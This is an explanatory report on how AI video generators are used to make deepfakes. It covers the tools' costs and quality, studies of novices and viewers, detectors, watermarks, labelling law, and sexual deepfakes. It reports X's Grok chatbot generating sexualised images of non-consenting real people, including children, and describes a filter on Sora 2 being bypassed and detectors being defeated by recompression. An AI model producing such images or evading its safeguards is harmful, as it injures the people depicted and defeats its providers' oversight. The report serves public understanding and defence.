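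OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora, and the product became unavailable on 26 April. *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the closure to the computing power Sora used. *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*, published by The Information, has since reported that the company intends to bring it back. Google replaced Veo in its Gemini app with a new family of models, Gemini Omni, according to Digital Camera World.

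Other companies had already filled the gap. Arena (2026) runs a site where people compare two videos without knowing which model made them and vote for the one they prefer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess, in which a larger gap means that the higher-rated side should win more often. On 1 December 2026, after almost 984,000 votes on text-to-video models, the ratings included these:

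| Model | Maker | Access | Arena rating | Median cost per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | Hosted | 1,541 | $0.70 |
| Kling 4.0 | Kuaishou | Hosted | 1,505 | $1.54 |
| Grok Imagine Video 1.5 | xAI | Hosted | 1,487 | $0.96 |
| Seedance 2.5 (720p) | ByteDance | Hosted | 1,487 | $2.31 |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | Hosted | 1,476 | $2.00 |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | Open weights | 1,456 | $0.80 |
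| Veo 3.1, with sound | Google | Hosted | 1,364 | $3.20 |

Clip length varies by model, so the costs are only roughly comparable. Two earlier versions of Omni are second and third, and Kling is fourth. MiniMax H3 is eleventh, but it trails the leader by only 85 points, which on the usual Elo scale means that voters would prefer the leader about 62 per cent of the time.

The open model does even better when it starts from a photograph, which is closer to what someone faking a real person would do. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* ranks models on how well they turn a picture into video with sound, using votes from its own evaluators. MiniMax H3 had the top score in autumn 2026, 1,140, but it was statistically tied with several others, and the list did not yet include Omni 1.2 Flash. Prices among the tied models ranged from $2.55 a minute for FLUX 3 Max to $34.12 for Seedance 2.5, so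 paying more did not reliably buy a better result.

Prices have fallen quickly. In 2019 Lee spent hundreds of dollars on rented hardware for a single video. In an earlier snapshot from Artificial Analysis, a minute of Veo 3.1 cost $24. TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), which draws on Google's price list, lists the newer model at about 10 cents a second at the same resolution, or a little over $6 a minute. At the lower 720p setting, a 15-second clip costs about $1.04. Oberoi (2026) notes in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that people without a subscription can try some of its features for free through two other Google products.

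### How long and how consistent

Omni 1.2 Flash generates 3 to 15 seconds of video at a time. The user can extend the clip in steps to 30 seconds and supply up to six reference images to keep a person looking the same. gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026) puts the usual length across current models at 15 to 30 seconds and says that buyers now expect sound as standard.

Thirty seconds is long enough for a fake phone video of a politician making one remark, but not for a speech or an interview. A five-minute scene would take at least ten such clips. Google would charge only about $21 for them at 720p, but the maker would have to keep the face, voice, clothes and room the same in every clip. According to Google's model card for the first version of Omni, complex motion, accurate lettering and complete consistency through a series of edits remained difficult.

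Seedance 2.0 produces several shots and the cuts between them in one pass, which, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, helps keep characters and scenes consistent. The problem had not gone away by November 2026. *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？*, a hands-on comparison of four leading models by the Chinese technology site DoNews, relayed complaints from professional video makers. They said that a character's face could change from one shot to the next, noodles moved wrongly on chopsticks, and Chinese shop signs came out as gibberish. They also had to keep retrying, and a handful of test videos used up 100 yuan, about $15. If one attempt in four is usable, each usable clip costs four times the listed price.

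These complaints come from people making drama and advertising, who need many shots to match. A deceiver often needs only one shot, so skill in directing a model matters less for a short clip meant to look like casual footage, where a shaky picture and poor lighting can even help.

General-purpose AI agents have started to take over some of the planning and assembly too. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nate Herk, who makes videos about AI, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a single open-ended instruction to make a YouTube video about its own release. It did the research, wrote a script, used other tools to produce a cloned voice and an on-screen presenter, and edited the result with music. The video was explanatory and not meant to deceive, but a fake interview would involve many of the same steps.

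### Live calls and private people

A live video call is harder to fake than a recorded clip because a bad result can't be redone. At 25 frames a second, the software has 40 milliseconds to produce each frame, while an ordinary diffusion model may take minutes to generate a few seconds of video. A face swapper that needs only one photo is better suited because it generates each frame in a single pass. Sar and colleagues mention real-time systems that alter video and voices within milliseconds.

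The impostor also has to hold a conversation. A hand in front of the face or a sharp turn of the head can break the swap, and an unexpected question can expose somebody who doesn't know the answer. Poor picture quality helps the impostor, and Lyu thought deepfakes were already good enough by January 2026 to fool ordinary viewers on low-resolution calls. He expected the next step to be fully synthetic participants, generated in real time, that react to what people say. They would not need an actor, but a person or a language model would still have to supply their words.

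A shortage of pictures protects private people less than it once did. Software can now work from one photo on a social media profile and a voice message. These leave out how the person moves, laughs, gestures and phrases things, which relatives and colleagues, the people most likely to receive the fake, know well. To get around this, the maker can keep the fake short and blurry or collect more material, which takes patience and access more than technical skill. Lyu thinks this gap will narrow too, because developers are building models that capture how someone moves and speaks in different situations as well as how they look.

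### Why hosted services refuse and open weights cannot

The provider of a hosted service can check the description before generating anything, refuse certain uploaded pictures, examine the finished video before handing it over, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. It can also mark the output, as Google does with an invisible watermark.

Rules about real people generally try to establish consent. HeyGen asked the Axios reporter for a video in which she agreed to the use of her likeness. According to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash*, users have to record themselves reading a series of numbers aloud to set up an avatar with Gemini Omni, so a stranger's photo is not enough. Arzheimer had to delete a mild expletive and a mention of identity theft from his script, but he wondered whether HeyGen would have noticed if he had uploaded footage of a head of government.

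Other rules block the riskier functions. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* says that at launch the company restricted uploads of all videos and of images showing realistic people. Omni can change what a person says in an existing video, in effect making a lip-sync fake, and Google held that function back in May 2026 while it studied how to offer it safely. Google also doesn't let people in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom use Omni to edit uploaded videos, according to Agentpedia, a blog for developers, which cites Google's documentation.

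These refusals affect ordinary users as well as deceivers. *中国AI视频模型比拼* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in October 2026 SuperCLUE, a Chinese test of image-to-video models, gave Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash and PixVerse V6 zero marks on some tasks because restrictions on real people, clip length or content had stopped them producing anything. MiniMax H3 came first. The scores therefore reflect both the quality of a model's output and how much the model allows.

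The filters also make mistakes. Sora 2 blocked requests that named certain leaders, but NewsGuard once obtained a lookalike of a public figure whom the rules should have protected, a result it could not repeat in mid-October 2025. Someone who wants to deceive on a hosted service may therefore spend more effort getting around refusals than making the video, and their attempts leave a record with the provider.

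None of this applies to someone running an open-weight model on a private computer. The downloaded file contains the network's weights, but the checks on requests and finished videos are separate programs that the provider runs. A licence can forbid deceptive uses, but the developer cannot see what a user types. A developer can also leave some kinds of material out of the training data, which does affect the downloaded model. This is a weak barrier to copying someone's likeness, because a model that can animate a photograph of anyone does not need that person in its training data.

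Until recently, people who avoided hosted services had to accept worse video, and those with cheap hardware may still have to. RCTV reports that LTX-2.3, an open-weight model from Lightricks, runs on a consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory, the same amount as the better of the University College London group's cards. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, MiniMax H3 scores 1,159 and the two versions of LTX-2.3 score 885 and 836, so evaluators would choose H3 over either version more than four times in five. Someone whose computer can't run H3 can rent a more powerful computer by the hour, as Lee did in 2019.

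## How well can newcomers make fakes, and can viewers spot them?

One reporter's passable fake shows that a beginner can succeed, but not how many beginners would. Pulak Mehta and colleagues, most of them at New York University, tried to find out in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* They knew of no earlier experiment like theirs.

### Two hours to make a deepfake of Kevin

Participants had to make a fake video of Kevin, a member of the research team, saying, "Hello everyone, my name is Kevin and this is a Deepfake video." They received three videos of Kevin, each about an hour long, and a six-second recording of someone else speaking the sentence. They had two hours to fake the picture and the voice and combine them. An attempt counted as a success if the participant had used a tool for both parts and combined the results, regardless of quality.

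The researchers recruited students through a university mailing list and grouped them by the courses they had taken. Of the 39 who finished the first round, 10 had taken only introductory computing, 10 had taken several computing courses but none in machine learning, 11 had studied machine learning, and 8 had studied visual effects. The study called them novices because they had no direct expertise in deepfakes, but none of them was new to computers.

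In the first round, participants could use any tool they found. Anyone stuck for more than 10 minutes could ask a researcher, who would suggest a direction but not fix the problem. In the second round, the same people had to use two free programs, Real-Time Voice Cloning for the voice and Wav2Lip for the mouth, with short tutorials for both. Only 29 completed this round.

| Result | Any tool (39 people) | Prescribed tools (29 people) |
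|---|---|---|
| Fake picture and voice | 9 (23.1%) | 17 (58.6%) |
| Fake picture only | 6 | 0 |
| Fake voice only | 4 | 9 |
| Neither | 20 | 3 |

Groups this small leave a lot of room for chance. If a share p of n people succeed, a standard estimate of the range in which the true rate probably lies, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

At 95 per cent confidence (z = 1.96), the formula gives roughly 13 to 38 per cent for the first round and 41 to 74 per cent for the second.

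The ranges don't overlap, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. By the second round, participants had already spent two hours on the same task with the same footage. The ten who did not return may have been those who found it hardest. If all ten had returned and failed, the second-round rate would have been 17 out of 39, or 44 per cent, which is still well above 23 per cent. Dropouts alone therefore don't explain the improvement, though practice may explain some of it.

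### Why finding and running the tool was the hard part

Mehta and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was identifying the right tool, followed by getting it to work. But of participants' 28 requests for help in the first round, 14 were about debugging and only 4 about finding a tool. People who have picked an unsuitable program may not realise it, so the requests probably understate how much a bad choice held them back. Some participants used phone apps such as Reface, which mostly put faces into ready-made clips with fixed sound. Only one used Wav2Lip.

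Debugging was hard because much of the best free software was research code. Many of the programs needed Windows, a particular make of graphics card, or downloads of several gigabytes. Google Colab, a website that runs code on Google's computers, got around the hardware problem, but 10 of the 14 debugging requests came from people using it. In the second round, some participants were stuck until they switched from Safari to Chrome. About 40 per cent of participants lost motivation during the first round, for reasons that included long debugging and a lack of coding knowledge.

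Very little of this resembles the skill Ume brought to the Cruise clips. The models were already trained, so the remaining difficulty was the usual one of installing unfamiliar software. Mehta and colleagues did not publish success rates for each group, so we can't tell from the experiment how much a computing background helped.

### Did the fakes fool anyone?

The researchers ran the first-round videos through Deepware, a detection service that uses four algorithms. It rated 53.3 per cent as fake and 26.7 per cent as suspicious, and passed the remaining 20 per cent. These shares match eight, four and three of the 15 videos with a faked picture. The paper's abstract gives the share classified as fake as 80 per cent, which includes the suspicious videos.

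One student with a visual-effects background altered the lips by hand in a video editor, and one detection algorithm scored the video 7 out of 100, where 100 means fake. The video was closer to a cheapfake than a deepfake, so software built to find traces of machine learning had little to detect.

Five human examiners, aged 20 to 29, judged every video to be fake when they watched it with sound, but the person in each clip announces that it is a deepfake, so this is weaker evidence that viewers can spot fakes. The examiners' comments on the face, voice and lip movements are more useful. In the first round, they found that only about a quarter of the videos had a face that looked like Kevin's, and that no voice was a close match. In the second, they agreed that the muted videos looked realistic and undistorted, but that the voice was only vaguely like Kevin's and the lips were slightly out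 of time in places. Deepware rated all of these videos suspicious, although its algorithms disagreed, with one scoring them 95 to 99 and two others scoring them 17 to 32.

By 2023, a student with the right program and a tutorial could make a deepfake video with decent visuals but a weaker voice. Voice cloning has improved a great deal since.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with newer tools. A deepfake researcher wrote in Fortune (2025) that "just about anyone can now make a deepfake video", but this is an expert's opinion. He also cited an estimate from the security firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfakes online rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025. The article gives the annual growth as nearly 900 per cent, but a sixteenfold rise in two years is about 300 per cent a year. The estimate doesn't show how many people made the deepfakes, because one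 person can now make hundreds.

More people would almost certainly finish in a repeat of the study, since a hosted service leaves nothing to install or debug. It is less obvious whether their fakes would convince anyone, but recent tests of viewers give some idea, because the researchers often make the clips using very little skill.

### How often viewers recognise generated clips

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) started with 271 real clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. Google's Gemini model wrote a description of each clip, and seven video generators used the descriptions to make 2,420 fakes, in some cases also using the real clip's first frame. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then judged muted five-second clips, half of them fake. They spotted 52.6 per cent of the new fakes, compared with 74.5 and 69.8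 per cent of the fakes from two other collections, which consist largely of face swaps and animated faces.

Viewers called 52.6 per cent of the generated clips fake, and 24 per cent of the real ones. Shykula and colleagues, whose subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", describe the first figure as barely above chance, which compares it with 50 per cent. The right comparison is with the 24 per cent, because someone who is only guessing calls real and generated clips fake equally often, whatever that rate is. Shykula and colleagues explain in a supplement that viewers would probably have called about 24 per cent of perfect fakes fake too.

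Three other tests allow the same comparison. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of film-like scenes, historical footage and nature, each lasting 8 to 12 seconds. Half of the clips were real, and participants were right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, assembled 17,886 clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Of these, 1,830 were real, and nine generators made the rest by continuing from the first frame of a real clip. Twenty reviewers labelled clips as real, generated or uncertain, with three judging each clip.

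In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, nine real and nine generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, they correctly identified 62.5 per cent as real or fake.

| Test | Generated clips called fake | Real clips called fake | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues (people speaking) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 28.6 |
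| Liang and colleagues (crises) | 60.3% | 22.8% | 37.5 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues (film, history, nature) | 57% | 36% | 21 |
| Xue and colleagues (everyday scenes) | 61.5% | 36.6% | 24.9 |

Viewers did better than guessing in every test, but never did well. The largest margin over guessing probably overstates how well ordinary viewers would do, because Liang and colleagues' reviewers got a lot of practice by judging roughly 2,700 clips each. The generated clips also lasted 2 to 8 seconds, while the real ones averaged 10, so reviewers could have learned to trust longer clips.

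### Why some clips are easier to spot

How easily viewers spot a fake depends heavily on the generator, but the most admired models are not always the hardest to spot. In Liang and colleagues' test, reviewers recognised 68.6 per cent of clips from open-weight models and 52.9 per cent of those from hosted ones. Seedance 2.0 was the hardest to spot, at 40.7 per cent. Shykula and colleagues found the reverse. Their viewers' combined answers give recognition rates of 41 per cent for open-weight models and 65 per cent for hosted ones. Some of the open models had the advantage of starting from a real frame, but the gap remained for clips made from text alone, at 47 and 65 per cent.

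The subject of the clips may explain the difference. Crisis footage is full of smoke, water and crowds, which weaker models handle badly. A person talking to a fixed camera moves very little, so a weaker model has fewer chances to make mistakes. The polish that wins votes on comparison sites may even make such a clip look suspicious.

A real first frame helps for a similar reason. It supplies the face, lighting and background, so the model only has to generate the movement. In Shykula and colleagues' test, viewers identified as fake only 25.2 per cent of the clips that LTX-2.3 animated from a real frame, about the same rate at which they wrongly called real clips fake. LTX-2.3 can run on a home graphics card, though the researchers used a much more powerful one, which took about three minutes per clip.

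Sarfraz and colleagues seem to contradict this. Their viewers recognised 79 per cent of clips animated from a still picture, 49 per cent of clips in which software had extended real footage beyond its original frame, and 43 per cent of clips made from text. But the study used a different generator for each technique, with an earlier LTX model animating the stills and Veo 3 producing the text-to-video clips, and it had only six clips of each kind. The 43 per cent may therefore reflect Veo 3 more than text-to-video as a method.

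Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues also mistook about half of the real nature clips for AI. Participants called 57 per cent of generated clips and 36 per cent of real ones AI-made, slightly under half overall. These averages don't support the researchers' conclusion that people are biased towards assuming a video is synthetic.

Most of these clips show strangers or scenery. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), participants had to decide whether a clip really showed a named person. They rejected 73.3 per cent of the fakes and were right 80.8 per cent of the time overall. Viewers who know a face can compare the clip with it, which may have helped, but the fakes were also different.

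Detection rates also depend on how researchers test viewers. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably picked the synthetic clip from a pair. People scrolling through social media usually have no genuine version for comparison and no warning. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* describes an experiment in which 33 per cent of people who unknowingly watched a deepfake noticed something odd, compared with 34 per cent of people who saw only real videos. When the researchers told another group to expect a deepfake, 78.4 per cent still failed to identify it.

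In most of these tests the researchers removed the sound, and viewers had no account name, caption or news report to check. Outside the laboratory, such clues can expose a fake or make it more believable. Viewers may also react to a flaw without recognising it as a sign of forgery. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, found that deepfake flaws made an educational video's message less credible.

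### Confidence and sharing

Xue and colleagues also asked participants to predict their scores. The average prediction, 61.9 per cent, was almost exactly right, but people overestimated their rank among 100 American adults by about 13 places. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59 per cent right and got 45, while the top quarter expected 64 and got 82.

Luck accounts for some of this apparent overconfidence among the least able. With only 18 clips, the scores of people with identical ability would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual standard deviation was just under 14. Luck therefore probably lowered many of the scores in the bottom quarter and raised many of those at the top.

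After each clip, participants rated how certain they were of their judgment and how likely they would be to share the clip with family or friends. Participants who were more certain than their accuracy justified were more willing to share, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale for each standard deviation of excess certainty. This pattern held for clips they thought were real but reversed for clips they thought were AI-made. An overconfident viewer who mistakes a fake for real footage may therefore be especially likely to share it. These results are correlational, and asking people to judge each clip's origin may have changed what they were willing to share.

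People who used generative AI more, or rated their own AI literacy higher, did better at the task but overestimated their performance by more. Training people to recognise fakes could therefore make them more accurate but still overconfident.

### What detection software adds

Researchers often score detectors by AUROC, the chance that the software rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. One scored 94.3 on a newer set of face swaps and talking faces but 49.8 on the team's generated clips, where the best of the nine reached 69.7.

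The drop makes sense because a detector trained on face swaps learns to spot their faults, such as a badly blended edge, and a fully generated clip has no pasted face. Retraining can help, but unpredictably. When Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from a single open model, its average score rose from 76.0 to 82.3, and it scored above 93 on three of the four hosted generators. Its score on the fourth, Kling 3.0, barely changed. Retraining on LTX clips instead lowered the average to 72.3.

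Software can still detect some fakes that people miss. Three of the detectors scored between 79.5 and 83.8 on the animated LTX clips that viewers could hardly tell from real footage. But in *FakeParts* (2025), 80 participants judged 75.3 per cent of clips correctly and beat every automated method, though they struggled with Veo 2 clips and subtle edits. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) found that software may now outperform people on still images, but people remain better at recognising deepfake videos.

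Liang and colleagues give the clearest picture of how detectors would perform on a real platform. They set seven detectors to wrongly flag 5 per cent of real clips. On average, the detectors caught between 2.8 and 7.5 per cent of generated clips, depending on the generator. If 100 out of 10,000 uploaded clips were generated, such a detector would find perhaps five of them and wrongly flag 495 real ones.

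They also tested newer detectors, which are video-capable language models with further training in spotting fakes. These caught 46.0 per cent of the unaltered generated clips. When Liang and colleagues imitated the effects of sharing by recompressing the clips, halving their resolution, lowering their frame rate and adding a news badge, the rate fell to 1.4 per cent. Adding only the badge to a recompressed clip, which left the scene unchanged, cut the rate from 29.9 to 14.0 per cent.

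### Watermarks and provenance records

A company can watermark the video it generates with a visible logo or an invisible pattern in the pixels that its own software can find later. A clip is probably synthetic if the software finds the pattern, but a clip without one isn't necessarily real, because its generator may not add marks or someone may have removed the mark. People who run open-weight models on their own computers can often skip the marking step.

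Watermarks can also mislead detectors. Wang, Liu and Sun (2025), in *RobustSora*, removed visible watermarks from generated clips and added fake ones to real clips. Across ten detection models, the change in accuracy ranged from a 9.4-point fall to a 1.6-point rise. The models had partly learned to recognise the watermarks. In earlier tests that Wang and colleagues summarise, ordinary compression could weaken invisible watermarks, and an attacker who knew exactly how a scheme worked could remove or forge them.

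A provenance record is signed information attached to a file that describes how the file was captured, generated or edited. The camera or program calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. The main weakness is that the record is easy to lose. A screen recording doesn't keep it, and a website that recompresses uploads may drop it. A valid signature also proves only which device or program signed the file, so a camera can sign footage of a fake playing on a screen.

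Provenance records are therefore most useful to people who want to be believed, such as news agencies publishing their own footage. They do much less to expose deceivers, who can publish files without them. Most genuine videos also lack a record, so viewers can't treat a missing one as a warning.

### Labelling duties in late 2026

The European Union now requires both marks and labels. According to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, video and audio in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and a separate ban on systems that make sexual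 deepfakes without consent began the same day.

Deployers, the people and organisations that use these systems, have a different duty. They must disclose that a deepfake is artificial and label some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The news agency ANI's *EU Enforces Mandatory AI Content Labels to Combat Deepfakes* (2026) lists artistic, satirical and fictional works as exempt, but the Act still requires them to carry a disclosure, which can be discreet enough not to spoil the work. The Act does not count people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers, so many of the newcomers drawn in by easy tools have no duty to label what they make.

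The law applies to companies outside Europe if their output reaches users there, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The European Commission has also published a code of practice, which recommends that providers combine several kinds of marking because any one can fail. The code is voluntary, but providers that don't follow it must still mark their output, according to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard (2026). China has required visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated material since September 2025, which matters because several of the leading video models are Chinese.

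These rules will not stop fraudsters, who would already be breaking more serious laws. But the rules may lead ordinary users to make and share fewer unmarked clips, which would make it easier for platforms to label the clips automatically.

Labels on AI-generated videos may also lead viewers to doubt real ones. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, a study of 100 people, one group watched clips clearly labelled as AI-generated and another watched human-made clips. Both groups then watched human-made clips. The people who had seen the AI clips doubted the authenticity of the later clips more and were less confident in their judgements. Such doubt helps anyone caught on camera who wants to dismiss the recording as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

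## Who makes sexual deepfakes now that little skill is needed?

In 2019, when a convincing face swap still took a lot of practice and computing, the security company Deeptrace counted the deepfake videos it could find online. *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024) reports that 96 per cent of them were non-consensual pornography, mostly targeting famous women.

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest evidence of what happens when making a fake gets easier, because people wanted them before the easy tools existed and researchers have since counted makers, tools and targets several times. The term here covers any sexual image or video of a real person made with AI without that person's consent. Many campaigners avoid the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" suggests that the person agreed.

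### From hobbyists to automated services

At first, anyone who wanted a sexual deepfake had to learn to make one or find someone who could. In 2019, Deeptrace found about 100,000 members in deepfake communities on 13 platforms, where experienced makers helped beginners. People who didn't want to learn could pay a maker, and *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) reports more than 1,700 who took commissions. It also reports about 200 "undressing" services, where a user only has to upload a photo of a clothed person to get a fake nude within minutes.

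Hobbyists, paid makers and automated services all produced sexual deepfakes, and these groups overlapped. One undressing program already had more than 95,000 users in 2019, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). Its developer had trained it only on pictures of women, and it did not work on men. The audience then grew much larger. Fortune (2023) reported an estimate by the analysis company Graphika that 24 million people visited undressing websites in September 2023 alone, though some of them presumably made no images.

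In December 2025 the AI company xAI let people edit pictures with the chatbot built into the social network X. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* that an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a picture, generate the fake in private and post it somewhere else. After the change, a single public reply on X was enough. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that the chatbot produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children.

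Fontana and colleagues sampled 2 million public conversations with the chatbot from 19 February to 27 March 2026, after the company had restricted image generation to paying users. They analysed the roughly 50,000 in which the chatbot produced an image. An AI model flagged likely cases, and people checked its results. About 3 per cent of the 50,000 conversations, or 1,500, ended with a sexualised image of a real person who had not consented. Many users asked for partial changes to clothing, so a filter that looked only for requests for nudity would have missed much of the abuse.

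### Downloadable models of real people

Some makers distribute adapters, small add-on files that teach an image generator to draw one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied adapters by collecting the public records of every model that uploaders to a popular repository had tagged "celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439 such models, downloaded a total of 14.9 million times since November 2022.

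The researchers sorted 15,349 models from two repositories by hand, using the models' names and descriptions. They found that 2,083 depicted an identifiable person, and 96 per cent of those people were women. One person whom an uploader had tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Some uploaders reported using only 20 pictures, and one video tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Such a card is expensive for a home computer, and the 15 minutes doesn't include the time a beginner would spend collecting pictures and setting up the software.

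These figures don't count sexual deepfakes directly. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, and a download could lead to thousands of images or none. Only 14.5 per cent of the "celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", but the repository banned sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use.

Only 2,804 people had uploaded the models. One user had uploaded 975 of them, though almost half of the uploaders had shared just one. All the models together had earned about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model, so tips were probably not much of a motive.

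### From celebrities to private people

The clearest sign that targets have changed comes from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a board where people ask others to make sexual images. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, collected 3,661 threads from 27 January to 8 March 2026. They used software to identify 15,902 sexual images that AI had generated or altered. They also counted all 8,203 videos, because more than 98 per cent of the 200 they checked were AI-generated sexual content. They then used an AI model to sort the targets into celebrities and private people, counting anyone with over 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity.

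Private people were the targets in 55.8 per cent of the material, compared with 4.7 per cent in earlier research. They were the targets of about three-quarters of the 16,876 requests. Having few public pictures no longer protected people, because one photograph was now enough to make a deepfake. Some services charged as little as six cents an image. Private people appeared in 60.3 per cent of videos, which usually start from a single photo, and in 53.5 per cent of still images.

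But the jump from 4.7 to 55.8 per cent probably exaggerates the change, because the largest site earlier researchers studied allowed only celebrities as targets, while 4chan's board had no such rule. The AI model that sorted the targets was also right on only 88 of 100 test images. If all its mistakes went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as about 44 per cent or as high as about 68 per cent.

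The share of private people varies a lot from place to place, even within the same few months:

| Material | Period | Private people among targets |
|---|---|---|
| Images from the chatbot on X (Fontana and colleagues) | February to March 2026 | 22.7% |
| Images and videos on 4chan (Cui and colleagues) | January to March 2026 | 55.8% |
| Requests on 4chan (Cui and colleagues) | January to March 2026 | 74.8% |

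Fontana and colleagues counted online content creators separately, and this group made up another 25.1 per cent of the targets on X. No one can give a reliable share for all sexual deepfakes, because most of those made by automated services never appear in public.

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) read 1,000 opening posts from the same 4chan board and judged that 86.1 per cent were requests for sexual deepfakes. Posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

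Many of these people still relied on someone else's skill. Face-matching software found a response to only 22.6 per cent of the requests that Cui and colleagues studied, although it missed some. Sixty-one makers who posted under fixed names produced 21 per cent of all the material, and 17 of them gave others technical advice. Some also influenced who was targeted by accepting only requests for deepfakes of private people, or by favouring requests that included the woman's name and her relationship to the person asking. Data from a request board probably overstate how many people still need help, because anyone happy with an automated service has no reason to post there.

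### Surveys and schools

Surveys can reach people whom public forums miss. Sippy and colleagues questioned 1,403 British adults in mid-2024, and 8 per cent said they had made a deepfake of some kind. The question included harmless face swaps, so the share who had made a sexual deepfake was probably much smaller, though some people may not have admitted to making one. On average, 15 per cent said they had come across each harmful type of deepfake the survey covered, including pornography and scams.

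Abuse involving fake sexual images of private people was already common before AI made it easy. In a 2019 survey of 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, about 14 per cent said that someone had made a fake or digitally altered sexual image of them, shared one or threatened to. The question covered ordinary photo editing as well as deepfakes. Men reported this abuse more often than women did, which is hard to reconcile with the forums and model repositories, where nearly all the targets are women.

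Some of the best-documented cases involve schools. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 15 per cent of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. Journalists have counted public reports of such incidents at 90 schools since 2023, affecting more than 600 students. In South Korea, police recorded 156 deepfake sex crimes in 2021 and more than 800 in the first nine months of 2024, and most of the victims and offenders were teenagers. Press coverage may have led more victims to come forward, but it is unlikely to explain a fivefold rise.

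In 2019, a teenager with a few ordinary photos of a classmate, little money and no training usually could not have made a convincing deepfake to humiliate her.

### Generators inside ordinary-looking apps

Phone apps have brought these tools to people who would never visit a specialist forum. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* found that searches in Apple's and Google's app stores led to undressing apps, and that the stores often suggested searches that led to more. The apps had been downloaded 483 million times and had earned more than $122 million. Thirty-one were rated suitable for minors. The number of downloads is a poor measure of abuse, because many of the apps also have innocent uses.

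In a later test, the same group downloaded 135 such apps using accounts it had set up for 13-year-olds with parental controls turned on, according to 송 (2026), in *애플·구글 앱장터서 부모 통제 켠 13세 계정이 누디파이 앱 135개 내려받았다*. The stores rely on developers to declare their own age ratings.

General-purpose face-swapping apps, usually marketed as a way to make friends laugh, can be misused too. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 of these apps, and Indicator reported that 109 could produce sexual deepfakes. Another 16 blocked some attempts but allowed others.

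In November 2026, an investigation by the non-profit research group AI Forensics showed that some developers had deliberately hidden their apps' ability to make sexual images. One app offered hairstyles and outfits to people who installed it from the app store, but people who arrived through certain adverts on Meta's platforms could get a different interface that made sexual images. Yam News reported that the group traced 444 related apps, 48 of which were still in the two app stores on 11 September, and more than 84,000 matching adverts since January. Gangwar (2026) writes in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight* that the researchers traced the network to developers in China and a company in Hong Kong.

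Apple said the apps had followed its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers had replaced the content afterwards. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). Meta said it had acted against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising.

### How much do easier tools explain?

Easier tools best explain why more people can now become targets, since a single photo is enough to make a deepfake. Better models also seem to increase production. Uploads to the repository that Hawkins and colleagues studied jumped in August 2024, when a developer released a much-improved open-weight image model.

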